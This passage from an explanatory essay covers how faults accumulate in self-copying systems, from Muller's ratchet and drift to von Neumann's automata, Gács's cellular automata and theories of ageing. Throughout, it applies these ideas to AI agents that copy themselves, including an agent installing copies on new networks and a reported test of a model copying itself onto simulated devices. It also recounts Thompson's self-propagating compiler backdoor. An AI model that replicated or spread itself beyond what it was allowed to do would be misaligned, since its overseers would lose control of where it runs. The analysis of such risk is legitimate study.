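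*The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations* (Lynch, Bürger and colleagues, 1993) divides the process into three phases. In the first, the members of a new population hardly differ because they descend from one founder, so selection has little effect and faults accumulate at nearly the full mutation rate. A population of agents copied from one original would start out the same way. In the second phase, differences build up, selection becomes more effective, and the accumulation slows to a steady rate. The third begins when average survival falls to 1/R, below which each adult leaves fewer than one surviving offspring.

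Populations with high fertility can accumulate more faults before they shrink. If each fault lowers fitness by 2.5%, a population whose adults make two copies each starts to shrink at about 27 faults per individual, while one whose adults make a hundred copies each starts at about 182. An agent that can easily make many copies of itself could therefore carry many faults that go unnoticed if only its population size is tracked. A larger population helps little when the mutation rate is high. In Lynch and colleagues' simulations with U = 1, raising K from 32 to 2,048 lengthened survival by only about 50%, but at U below 0.1, survival time grows roughly in proportion to K.

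Very mild faults accumulate fastest but each does little damage, and lethal ones can't accumulate. Lynch and colleagues found that the most dangerous severity, s, lies in between, usually at 0.1 or less. A repair mechanism that softens faults without removing them could therefore shorten a lineage's life, by letting through faults that selection would otherwise have purged. They conjecture that mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, have lasted about a billion years without much recombination partly because they have no spare copies of key genes and have lost their proofreading, so a fault tends to be disastrous and disappears with its carrier. Similarly, an AI agent whose scaffold catches every error and carries on will survive faults that would have stopped an agent with a stricter scaffold, and will pass them to its copies.

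These models assume that no mutation is beneficial. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (Mawass, Matheson and colleagues, 2026) studied populations near the size at which beneficial and harmful mutations balance. In a smaller population, more harmful mutations spread to every member by chance, and fewer beneficial ones arise. In a constant environment, the second effect was 85% as strong as the first. When environmental change cut fitness by a tenth over 6,000 generations, the second effect was stronger. The populations reproduced sexually and their parameters came largely from human data, so the figures don't carry over to agents. But agents probably also need beneficial changes, because the services and software they rely on change much faster than the environment in the study.

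### The drift barrier

A change that has no effect on reproduction can still spread to a whole population by chance. Each of N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of everyone in the distant future, so a new neutral change takes over with probability 1/N. A harmful change takes over less often. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura puts its chance, relative to a neutral change, at about

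2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1).

For N = 10,000, a fault with s = 0.00001 is 90% as likely to take over as a neutral change. At s = 0.0001, which is 1/N, it is 31% as likely, and at s = 0.001 its chance is about four hundred-millionths of a neutral change's. Selection has almost no effect on faults with s much smaller than 1/N and stops nearly all those with s ten times larger than 1/N. The formula treats each fault separately. When records are copied whole, faults are inherited together and interfere with selection on one another, so selection fails at larger values of s than the formula predicts, as the 12% in the earlier example illustrates.

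Michael Lynch applied this reasoning to copying accuracy, in what biologists call the drift-barrier hypothesis. In a population without recombination, average fitness is e^(−U), so a lineage that lowers its U slightly gains an advantage of about the same size. The remaining gains shrink as copying improves. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* shows that the chance of a better copier taking over then falls until it reaches 1/N, the chance for a neutral mutation. Accuracy stops improving at that point, even if the chemistry would allow greater accuracy.

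Differences between species fit this account. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal*, mutation rates per DNA letter are a hundred to a thousand times lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, though the pattern is less clear among mammals. Experiments on bacteria count partly against another possible explanation for why mutation never stops, a physical limit on accuracy. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that after researchers deleted a mismatch-repair gene, bacterial populations evolved lower mutation rates by other routes, so the cells still had room to improve their accuracy.

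For agents, the hardware sets the accuracy of a file copy, and selection among agents doesn't change it. Selection can change how carefully agents edit themselves, because an agent's routines for testing edits are part of the record. Suppose a population of 100 agents has a routine that prevents one copying-related fault in every 500 copies. The advantage is about 0.002, well below 1/N = 0.01, so a descendant that lost the routine could spread almost as easily as one with a neutral change. U would then rise and faults would accumulate faster.

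### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a generation in which very few individuals reproduce. It has a lasting effect on drift, because drift over many generations depends on the harmonic mean of the population sizes, which small values dominate. A population of 10,000 that drops to one individual every tenth generation drifts, over the long run, like a constant population of about ten. By the 1/N rule, selection would then be too weak to reliably remove faults that reduce an individual's number of copies by less than about a tenth.

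A bottleneck of one individual can also advance the ratchet several steps at once. In the population with U = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a randomly chosen founder has five faults on average and less than a 1% chance of having none. All its descendants inherit those faults and accumulate new ones. *Diversifying selection and host adaptation in two endosymbiont genomes* describes this process as the standard explanation for the decayed genomes of bacteria that live inside other organisms and pass between hosts a few cells at a time. An agent that installs a single copy on each new network would put its record through the same kind of bottleneck.

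Biologists speed up the ratchet in the laboratory with bottlenecks. In *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe*, Andersson and Hughes (1996) grew 444 lineages of the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, repeatedly restarting each from a single cell. After about 1,700 generations, 1% of the lineages grew noticeably more slowly. Some had also lost the ability to make particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The decline was slow because bacteria copy DNA accurately, though the growth test would have missed small defects. Restarting from single cells gives selection almost no chance to remove faults, so the experiment mainly measures how fast faults arise and shows that later mutations didn't undo them. It doesn't show that large natural populations decay. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* points out that most natural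 strains of the related *E. coli* can still make all their amino acids, although this takes 59 essential genes and mutation disables any given gene about once in one to ten million generations.

Takagi and Yoshida (1980) varied the size of the bottleneck by keeping clones of the single-celled *Paramecium* as sets of 1, 3, 6 or 15 parallel lines, and replacing any line that stopped dividing with a cell from a sister line. The clones lasted an average of 142, 238, 303 and 386 cell divisions respectively. Lynch and Gabriel showed that their model could produce all four figures with similar mutation loads, a loss of fitness of between 0.1% and 0.17% per division. They objected to the view, held by many cell biologists, that such clones had a built-in lifespan, because the ability to divide declined gradually, which wouldn't be expected from a fixed programme.

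However, ordinary mutation may not fully explain how fast the decline was, because *Paramecium* and its relative *Tetrahymena* divide their working nucleus crudely and can lose whole chromosomes. *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena* reports 1.25 extinctions per bottleneck, against 0.01 and 0.06 in comparable experiments on yeast and bacteria, and attributes the difference mainly to gains and losses of chromosomes.

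Evidence from animals that reproduce without sex is mixed. *No signal of deleterious mutation accumulation in conserved gene sequences* compared 99 genes in eight asexual lineages of insects and their close relatives with the same genes in sexual species, and found no difference in how well selection removed harmful changes. This shows that losing sex needn't cause rapid decay, but the comparison could include only surviving lineages, so it would miss any that had died out from accumulated mutations.

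### Rebuilding clean records

Sex counteracts the ratchet because it can recreate the best class after it is lost. Suppose each parent has one fault, and the two faults are in genes on different chromosomes. If each offspring takes each gene from one parent at random, a quarter of the offspring inherit neither fault and a quarter inherit both. Recombination, the mixing of parts from different records, thus produces some individuals better than either parent and some worse than both. When selection removes one of the worse individuals, it removes two faults at once.

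Even a little genetic mixing can greatly extend a population's survival. In Lynch and Gabriel's simulations with U = 0.6, sex lengthened survival about tenfold in populations of four and a hundredfold in populations of eight. They concluded that sex practically eliminates meltdown in populations with more than about a dozen breeding individuals.

Bacteria don't have sex in this sense, but some take up pieces of DNA from their surroundings, including from dead cells. In the simulations of *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, DNA from the dead carried more faults on average than DNA from the living, because faulty cells died sooner. Taking it up therefore made the average cell slightly worse. Frequent enough uptake still stopped the ratchet, because now and then a cell replaced a faulty stretch with a sound one and left more descendants. Larger populations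 needed less uptake.

Recombination doesn't always stop faults from building up. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* simulated a billion gut bacteria in which recombination was 500 times more likely than mutation to reverse a given change, about ten times the highest ratio known in real bacteria. Fitness still declined because the faults were so mild and frequent that improved genomes couldn't spread before new faults arrived.

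Programmers do something similar when they merge work from different branches of a project. Suppose one lineage of agents has broken the part of its scaffold that retries failed downloads, while another has a sound scaffold but a false note saying that a working tool is broken. An agent with the second lineage's scaffold and the first lineage's notes has neither fault. This works only if the parts can be separated and still fit together, so the notes can't refer to tools the other scaffold lacks. The lineages must also have different faults, and a sound version of each part must survive in at least one of them.

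Merging also requires a way to tell which version of each part is sound. Standard merging tools compare both versions with their common ancestor and keep the changes made on either side. Where the changes overlap, a person has to choose. If the changes are faults, the merged agent has both sets. A useful merge therefore needs either tests of each part or many random mixtures and selection among them, as in sexual reproduction. Model weights are harder to merge because a skill or a fault rarely sits in a part that someone can swap out. Engineers can average the weights of models that descend from the same trained ancestor, but averaging tends to dilute a fault rather than remove it.

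## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines and reliability from unreliable parts

Eigen and Muller treated copying as an event with an error rate and left out the machinery that does it. In a cell, that machinery is encoded in the same genome that it copies. In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out how this is possible. In 1952 he took up the separate problem of how a machine can give correct answers when its parts keep failing.

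### A machine that carries its own description

A machine that builds another needs a full plan of it and rules for carrying out the plan, so machines seem able to build only things simpler than themselves, as a machine tool makes parts less complicated than itself. Self-reproduction seems even less possible, because the machine would need a plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann lays out machines on a grid of square cells. A plan must give the state of every cell and separate the entries with commas, so a machine that fills a rectangle of 1,000 cells needs a plan of at least 2,012 cells, which can't fit inside the machine.

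His solution has four parts. A universal constructor, A, builds any machine from a description of it. A copier, B, duplicates any description. A controller, C, switches A and B on in turn. The fourth part is a description of the other three, which he wrote as φ(A + B + C). In his 1949 lectures the machine floats among loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches and muscles, and the description is a chain of girders that encodes binary digits. Reproduction then takes three steps:

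1. C makes B turn the description into two copies.
2. C makes A read one copy and build a new A + B + C from the loose parts. A uses up that copy as it goes.
3. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose.

The offspring now has everything the parent had at the start, but the parent has lost its own description. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures and published them in 1966, notes that B must make a third copy for the parent to reproduce again.

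The regress stops because φ(A + B + C) does not have to describe itself. A follows the string as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it and would copy a meaningless string just as accurately. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the DNA regardless of its meaning. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) point out in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that von Neumann described this arrangement before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

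An agent that duplicates its weight file acts like B, the copier, and starting a model from that file corresponds to A, the constructor. But an agent that summarises its notes for its offspring is interpreting them, whereas von Neumann's machine copies its description without interpreting it, so a misunderstanding can enter the inherited record.

Von Neumann had B copy the description instead of the machine because B must probe each cell it copies. Probing a running machine could set off its parts and change it, while a description stays static. He also thought that a machine that tried to work out its own description by inspecting itself would probably run into logical paradoxes. Sayama and Nehaniv are more hopeful about self-inspection. They suggest that a strand of RNA that copies itself through its complement arguably reproduces this way, with no separate description, but they list a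 universal constructor that reproduces by self-inspection as an unsolved problem.

### Which changes the offspring inherit

Von Neumann then added a device D, which does something unrelated to reproduction, and included it in the description. He asked what would happen if one element anywhere changed at random.

| Where the change falls | Effect on reproduction | Do descendants inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
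| The running A, B or C | Usually fails | No |
| The description of A, B or C | The parent builds an altered offspring, which is usually sterile | Yes, but the line usually ends there |
| The description of D | Continues as before | Yes, and every descendant makes the altered D |

The offspring would not inherit damage to the parent's own D either, because A builds the offspring's D from the description. The wrong exchange rate in the bookkeeping agent's notes, however, is a change in the description of D.

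Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, turns this difference into a definition. An object's code is the part whose changes its offspring inherit. Its machine is the part that the code rebuilds each time, so changes to it are not inherited. The object counts as a self-reproducer only if removing the machine also stops the copying of the code. If the copying continues, the surroundings are doing it. Anthropic's test on simulated household devices would be a doubtful case, since the model directing the copying ran on a separate server.

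Damage to the machine can still become hereditary if it affects copying. Suppose B misprints one symbol in one of the two copies of the description. If the misprint is in the copy attached to the offspring, the offspring is sound, because A built it from the other copy, but the fault first appears in the grandchildren as a lasting mutation. If the misprint is in the copy that A reads, the offspring is defective but carries a correct description, so its own offspring will be sound if it can still reproduce.

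A fault in A can also perpetuate itself if the constructor it builds makes the same mistake. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a case involving a compiler, a program that turns source code into an executable program. His altered compiler inserted a backdoor into the login program. Whenever it compiled a new compiler from clean source code, it inserted the same alteration into that compiler. Someone inspecting the source code, which corresponds to von Neumann's description, would find nothing wrong in any generation.

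### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult an object's activities are, which need not match how intricate the object looks. He proposed a minimum level of complication below which a machine can only make simpler machines, and above which it can make machines at least as complicated as itself. For machines built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part, he thought the minimum would be "in the millions" of parts, though he said he had no good estimate.

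Von Neumann argued for the complexity threshold from two observations that seem to contradict each other. Machine tools make things simpler than themselves, but organisms make others like themselves, and their descendants have become more elaborate over time. Both can be true if machine tools are below the threshold and organisms are above it.

His construction supports the claim that sufficiently complicated machines can build more complicated ones. The size of A + B + C is fixed, but given φ(A + B + C + D) it will build a machine that also contains D, however elaborate D is. He had no comparable proof that simpler machines must make still simpler ones, and he lacked the measure of complication needed to state this exactly. The construction also does not explain where the description of D comes from. Von Neumann conceded that building a machine from a complete description adds no complication,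 because the description is already as complex as the machine. Growth in complication over generations therefore depends on useful changes to the description.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies von Neumann's scheme to language models and argues that random changes degrade a machine that can't reproduce but can become useful mutations in one that can. Reproduction alone doesn't prevent that degradation, as Muller's ratchet shows.

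The number of parts in the threshold depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that if whole organisms were parts, the problem of explaining self-reproduction would vanish by definition. In Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and compete, a single instruction copies one symbol into the offspring and another splits the offspring off. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated a billion random Avida programs at each of three lengths and found 170 that could reproduce. Six of them were only eight instructions long. An agent on an ordinary computer also has large ready-made parts, including a copy command and software installers, so it can reproduce with little machinery of its own. This doesn't make its descendants any more capable.

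### What later automata could withstand

Von Neumann's grid version is a cellular automaton, an array of cells that all change state by the same rule, each according to its own state and its neighbours'. Each of his cells has 29 possible states. He left the design unfinished. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento (1995) credits Thatcher with completing the constructor.

The machine needs empty, quiet cells around it, and von Neumann expected collisions with other active machines to cause unpredictable malfunctions. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes it as very unstable when noise changes the cells' states. Without such disturbances its copies never vary, so its offspring could inherit mutations but none arise. According to Sayama and Nehaniv, Yinusa and Nehaniv introduced mutations by hand in 2011. Some of their edits to the machine's description stopped reproduction,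 others made no difference, and a few produced lineages of greater complexity.

In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a much simpler self-copying pattern, a loop around which its instructions circulate. His loops made only exact copies and left debris that filled the grid. Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, published in 1999, overcame both limits. Sayama revised the rule to cover many more local situations, and in any it still didn't cover, a "dissolving" state spread through the pattern and erased it. Collisions then altered the loops' instructions, and the altered loops could often still reproduce. Faster-copying loops took over, although nothing in the program measured fitness. The loops shrank to the smallest size that could reproduce and kept evolving long after that.

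Evoloops evolved because they tolerated small irregularities, while badly damaged loops disappeared and freed their space. An agent's scaffold could be designed to treat errors the same way, but selection would still favour the agents that copied fastest, which in evoloops were the smallest loops.

LaBar and colleagues' random programs show that a lineage can also start with a faulty copier. Many miscopied themselves even with random mutation switched off, because their own instructions put symbols in the wrong places, but their offspring could still reproduce. The researchers called these programs "proto-replicators", since their descendants can become exact copiers. In the first study, every replicator of 15 or 30 instructions miscopied itself. That study allowed programs to allocate more space than their offspring needed, which could interfere with exact copying. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs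 in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) fixed the length at 15 and found that 22 of 75 replicators copied themselves exactly, while the other 53 were proto-replicators.

An agent could go through a similar change. Suppose its copying script always leaves out one folder. The first copy lacks the folder, but every later copy is exact because the script has nothing left to omit. The lineage would become stable by losing part of its record, and if reproduction didn't need anything in the folder, selection would not restore it.

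Most of the random replicators could evolve, but about 3% failed to double their fitness in 1,000 generations. All 58 replicators of length 15 evolved at least one new logical function in at least one of ten runs. The standard hand-written program did so in only one run of ten. In the 2016 study, the class of replicators that most readily became faster copiers was worse at evolving new functions, and vice versa. How well a replicator copies itself at first, or how quickly its copying improves, is therefore a poor guide to whether its lineage will gain other abilities.

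### Reproduction without repair

Von Neumann's automaton reproduces but doesn't repair itself. It carries a complete description that could serve as a reference copy, but no part of it compares the running machine with that description, so a damaged constructor stays damaged. If the parent still reproduces, the offspring usually starts with a sound constructor, much as restarting an agent clears a fault in its working system. Reproduction doesn't fix damage to the description, because the machine holds no better version.

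Sayama and Nehaniv list robustness to noise and self-repair among the open problems for machines of this kind. They wrote in 2024 that no artificial self-reproducer had yet achieved the self-maintenance that defines autopoiesis.

Von Neumann calculated that if any single failure were fatal, a brain of ten billion neurons, each active ten times a second, would last sixty years only if a neuron failed less than once in 2 × 10^20 activations. A computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes could run for seven hours only if a tube failed no more than about once in ten trillion activations. He doubted that tubes or neurons were that reliable. Engineers built computers to stop at the first error, because a person can locate one fault far more easily than several at once. An organism, he said, keeps going by ignoring errors that don't matter, and it blocks off a faulty region and works around it while trying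 to correct the fault.

### Majority voting

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on lectures at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) asked how to get reliable results from parts that sometimes fail. One method is to build three copies of a machine, give them the same input, and pass their answers to a voter that outputs the majority answer.

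Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three copies are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. The voter can also fail, with probability ε, and then outputs the opposite of the majority. The final answer is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability,

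p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Three of these voted groups can feed another voter, and so on. Starting from p = 0.1, the result depends on the voter:

| Rounds of voting | Error when ε = 0.01 | Error when ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.0374 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.0140 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.0103 | 0.423 |
| Limit | 0.0103 | 0.500 |

With the better voter, the error rate settles at about ε + 3ε², just above the voter's own failure rate ε. Voting with the worse one adds more errors than it removes, so the error rate drifts towards one half.

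The threshold is ε = 1/6. An error probability of exactly one half never changes, since a majority vote among random answers is also random. Near one half, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.5 × (1 − 2ε). When ε is below 1/6, this factor is greater than 1 and answers that start slightly better than chance improve, while above 1/6 they get worse. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 0.9, so each round removes about a tenth of the remaining advantage over chance.

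This calculation assumes that all three inputs to a voter should agree. In a real network, many components combine signals that are supposed to differ, and errors add up at those components. Von Neumann's full proof alternates these operations with voting and requires ε below 0.0073, though he thought more voting could raise that limit. Each additional step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the number of components. A chain of 20 would need about 3.5 billion, and von Neumann called the method impractical.

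His alternative, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of many lines and counts the signal as "on" if nearly all of them are. Ordinary operations increase the share of wrong lines, so after each one a "restoring organ" takes the majority value from groups of three lines. Without further failures, this would reduce the share of wrong lines from 21% to about 12%. The wiring must shuffle the lines between stages because lines from the same component go wrong together, and a majority vote can't correct three identical errors.

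Copies of one agent have the same problem, because they share their parent's faults. Suppose three copies each give wrong answers 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a perfect voter reduces the rate to 2.8%. If an inherited fault makes all three wrong together in 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent, the vote is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more copies could not bring the rate below 5%. Voting is therefore better at correcting independent errors during operation than faults in a record that all the copies inherit.

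### Cells that keep correcting one another

Von Neumann's circuits deal with errors as a signal passes through. Long-term storage is a different problem because, as Gács (1986) argued, stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Correction has to happen constantly and throughout the machine. Periodically comparing two computers doesn't help, since both will probably have developed faults between comparisons.

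In a row of cells that should all contain 0, noise that can change any cell will eventually produce a long stretch of 1s. A cell well inside the stretch has only 1s around it, and a cell at the edge has both 0s and 1s, so neither has enough local information to determine which side is the error. Many researchers believed that every noisy one-dimensional cellular automaton must eventually lose all information about its starting state, a claim known as the positive rates conjecture. The geometry of two dimensions makes errors easier to correct, and Andrei Toom had found two-dimensional rules that preserve this information despite noise.

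Gács refuted the conjecture in 1986 with an automaton in which cells form blocks. The cells of a block jointly simulate one cell of a similar but more reliable automaton, whose cells also form blocks, and so on up an infinite hierarchy. A block can correct an isolated fault among its members, so it takes at least two faults close together to cause a fault at the next level. The probability of a fault at each level is therefore roughly the square of the probability at the level below. If the lowest level goes wrong once in a thousand times, the next two levels go wrong about once in a million and once in a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The blocks are patterns in the cells, so noise damages them too, and the automaton must keep rebuilding them. Gács (2023) says in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that nobody has found a simpler example.

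The proof assumes an infinite row of cells. It also assumes that faults are rare and temporary, and that they change the cells' states but never their update rule. Gács (2018) notes in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that any finite noisy array eventually loses its stored information, though in some automata the time this takes grows exponentially with size. Most of these constructions must also start with the hierarchy already in place. The 2018 construction can build its hierarchy from identical cells if it stores only a little information.

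Gács's proof assumes that neither faults nor edits can change the rule, which is the hardest of its assumptions for a self-repairing agent to meet. The agent's routine for finding and correcting faults is ordinary code, which the agent may be able to rewrite, and a mistaken edit to that routine would affect every later correction.

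## Repair without reproduction: autopoiesis, repair systems and ageing

Von Neumann's constructor reproduces but can't repair itself. A mule, by contrast, heals its cuts and replaces its blood cells for thirty years or more, yet almost never has a foal. Mules are an awkward exception to any definition of life that requires reproduction, but Maturana and Varela's definition doesn't require it and so includes them as ordinary living things.

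### A system that makes its own parts

Biologists often define life by a list of traits. Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* gives a typical list that includes metabolism, growth, self-replication and evolution. Maturana, who taught biology to medical students in Santiago, found that he couldn't tell when such a list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was.

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines living systems by their organisation. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in space. In a bacterium, enzymes make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. A car's parts also work together, but they don't produce one another. An AI agent that restarts its own process and restores its own files is closer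 to the car, because it doesn't make the chips it runs on.

Reproduction is secondary in the theory of autopoiesis because a unit must exist before it can be reproduced. Evolution comes later still because it needs reproduction with variation. The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't settle what happened first in history. Eigen's RNA strands would have copied one another before any of them had a membrane to maintain. Maturana and Varela could reply that such strands were not yet alive, but that follows from their definition of life and is not evidence for it.

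An autopoietic system keeps its identity as long as it keeps producing itself, however much it changes otherwise. Maturana and Varela add that a machine's purpose comes from the person describing it and is not part of the machine's organisation. Maintenance in their sense therefore doesn't protect usefulness. An agent that kept itself running while its bookkeeping grew steadily worse would still be maintaining itself by their definition.

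They also distinguish two ways of making many copies. If every copy comes from one unchanging model, a change in one copy never reaches another, and the population can't evolve. If each copy is the model for the next, changes pass to later copies. Agents that people install from one master file are copies of the first kind, and agents that copy their own current code and notes produce the second kind.

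### A membrane that mends itself

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, showed the idea at work in a small computer simulation. Particles of substrate, the raw material, wander over a grid that also holds a catalyst. The simulation has three reactions:

- The catalyst turns two substrate particles into one link.
- Links bond to one another and form chains.
- Any link may decay at random into two substrate particles.

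Substrate can pass through a chain, but links and the catalyst can't. When a chain closes around the catalyst, it becomes a membrane that lets substrate in and keeps new links inside. Eventually a link in the membrane decays and leaves a gap, which closes when a loose link drifts in and bonds to the broken ends.

In the 1990s Barry McMullin set out to rebuild the program and found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the published results (McMullin, 1997). McMullin and Varela (1997), in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, traced these to a rule missing from the 1974 description, which stops loose links next to a chain from bonding with each other. Without the rule, links inside the membrane join into chains that can't move, and few remain free to fill a gap. McMullin and Varela found the rule only by reading unpublished source code for an early version of the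 model.

A cell without the missing rule looks healthy until its membrane breaks. If such cells could divide, and one in a hundred suffered a break before dividing, losing the ability to mend would reduce a lineage's copies by only about 1%. In a small population, chance easily outweighs such weak selection. Any self-repairing system has this weakness, because selection can act on a broken repair routine only when there is damage to repair. The routine therefore decays more easily when damage is rare.

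### What repairs the repairer?

The 1974 simulation has no rule that creates or destroys a catalyst. The simulated cell therefore repairs its membrane using a catalyst that never wears out, and real cells have no such part.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had worked on this problem since 1958, using models he called metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R) systems. He wrote metabolism as a function f that turns materials A into products B. The enzymes that perform f wear out, so the system also needs a repair function Φ, which takes products from B and makes a new f. Φ wears out too. A second repair function could replace it, but that one would need a third, and so on without end.

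Rosen's answer was that the system's own products can replace the repairer, Φ. When Φ acts on one of these products, b, it yields the metabolism, f, so Φ(b) = f. If no two possible repairers would make the same metabolism from b, then f is enough to identify Φ. The missing function is this inverse, from f back to Φ, and b supplies it. The metabolism makes b, the repairer makes the metabolism, and b and the metabolism together determine the repairer, so the loop needs nothing from outside except materials.

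The main objection is that the mathematics doesn't include a mechanism by which a cell could do this. Rosen assumed that different repairers always make different metabolisms, but nothing in chemistry guarantees it. Even where the assumption holds, the inverse only matches each metabolism to its repairer and doesn't give the cell a way to make that repairer.

Letelier, Marín and Mpodozis (2003), in *Autopoietic and (M,R) systems*, argue that Rosen's theory and autopoiesis are deeply linked conceptually, although they had developed almost separately. Later work has tried to replace Rosen's inverse with chemistry. The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr based his version on how cells make proteins, and López-Díaz and Gershenson (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, extend it to systems that change over time. In a cell, the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, also builds the proteins of new ribosomes.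 Each new protein then folds by itself under the right conditions inside the cell, which the cell's other proteins maintain. A ribosome does not have to repair itself, because the cell can break it down and use another made by older ribosomes.

### Repair with and without an original

Cells use two methods of repair that differ in what they can restore. One compares the damaged part with a reference copy. DNA has two strands, and each base on one strand determines the base opposite, A with T and G with C. When a chemical damages a base, enzymes cut it out and fill the gap using the other strand as a template. They need no information about what the sequence does, so they restore useless stretches as accurately as vital ones.

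This method depends on knowing which version is the original, and it can't improve on that original. After a copying error both letters are normal but don't match, so the cell has to identify the new strand. The bacterium *E. coli* puts chemical marks on its DNA some time after copying it, and its repair enzymes correct the strand that has no marks yet. If they miss the error before the next round of copying, one of the daughter cells gets the error on both strands. The strands then match, so later repairs preserve the mistake.

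The other method aims to restore function without a stored original. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration* (Akbergenov, Wolfer and colleagues, 2025) describes how proteins called chaperones recognise misfolded proteins and help them refold, while the cell breaks down those that are beyond help. A chaperone has no pattern of the correct shape, so it responds to signs of misfolding, such as exposed greasy patches that a well-folded protein hides inside. Similarly, a scar closes the skin without rebuilding what was there, and any loose link can fill any gap in the simulated membrane.

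Repair that doesn't rely on a stored original can cope with new kinds of damage, but it restores only what it checks. A chaperone can't correct a wrong amino acid in a protein, because folding gives it no information about which one belongs there. Similarly, an agent that rewrites a broken script until its tests pass can break features that no test covers. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking one such feature, the feature has only a 37% chance of being intact after a hundred rewrites, even though every rewrite passed the tests. Restoring the script from a backup each time would keep these errors from accumulating, but it would also bring back any bug in the backup and discard the agent's later improvements.

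### Orgel's feedback loop

Proteins do the copying, checking and repairing, and ribosomes make them far less accurately than cells copy DNA. In *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* (2022), Shcherbakov and colleagues put the error rate at about one in 10,000 for ribosomes and one in 100 million for DNA copying. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that some of those errors must fall in the proteins that make proteins. Slightly faulty machinery would then build its own replacement with more faults, and so on until the cell died. He proposed this as a cause of ageing, which became known as the error catastrophe theory. It differs from Eigen's threshold because the genes can stay perfect while the cell's machinery decays.

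If e is the present error rate, the next one is

e′ = αe + β,

where β is the error rate of flawless machinery and α measures how strongly present errors add to future ones. With β at one error per 10,000 amino acids, the rate develops like this:

| Rounds of replacement | Errors per 10,000, α = 0.5 | Errors per 10,000, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 9.9 |
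| 10 | 2.00 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 225 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 1,419 |

When α is below 1, the error rate settles at β / (1 − α), which is twice the rate of flawless machinery at α = 0.5 and fifty times that rate at α = 0.98. When α is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising, and better machinery only delays the rise. At α = 1.2, halving β delays any given high level of error by about four rounds.

Orgel's 1963 paper treated runaway errors as inevitable. In 1970 he published a correction accepting that α could be below 1 and that errors could therefore level off. Experiments soon showed this levelling off in bacteria. Wojtyk and Goldstein, in *Clonal Selection in Cultured Human Fibroblasts*, cite work in which the drug streptomycin raised the error rate of *E. coli* to fifty times normal. The rate stayed there, and the population grew more slowly but didn't die out.

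Their own experiment contradicted the theory more strongly. They grew human skin cells through most of the limited number of divisions such cells can undergo, and measured errors at 13 stages by giving cell extracts an artificial message to translate. The error rate fell more than tenfold, from 0.27% to 0.025%, as the cells neared the end of their dividing life. When they grew 12 clones, each from a single cell, none became more accurate, and in two of them errors rose three- to fivefold. They concluded that selection had improved the mixed culture, because the more accurate lines divided faster and took over.

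By the end of the century most researchers had abandoned the theory. Huber Warner's encyclopedia article *Theories of Biological Aging* explains that attempts to find more errors in old proteins generally failed, and that cells break down many of the faulty proteins they make. This breakdown probably helps keep α low, because destroying a faulty ribosome stops it from making more proteins.

More sensitive methods have since found some increase in errors with age. Böttger, Santhosh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Translational error in mice increases with ageing in an organ-dependent manner*, measured how often ribosomes run past the stop signal. Between 3 and 18 months of age, these errors became 75% more common in muscle and 50% more common in the brain, but no more common in the liver. These rises are modest compared with what a runaway could produce. Mice replace most of their proteins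 within weeks, so fifteen months allow about thirty rounds of replacement, enough for a runaway at α = 1.2 to raise the error rate over a thousandfold. In fruit flies, *Premature termination codon readthrough in Drosophila* reports more such errors in older adults than in newly hatched ones, but no further increase in very old flies.

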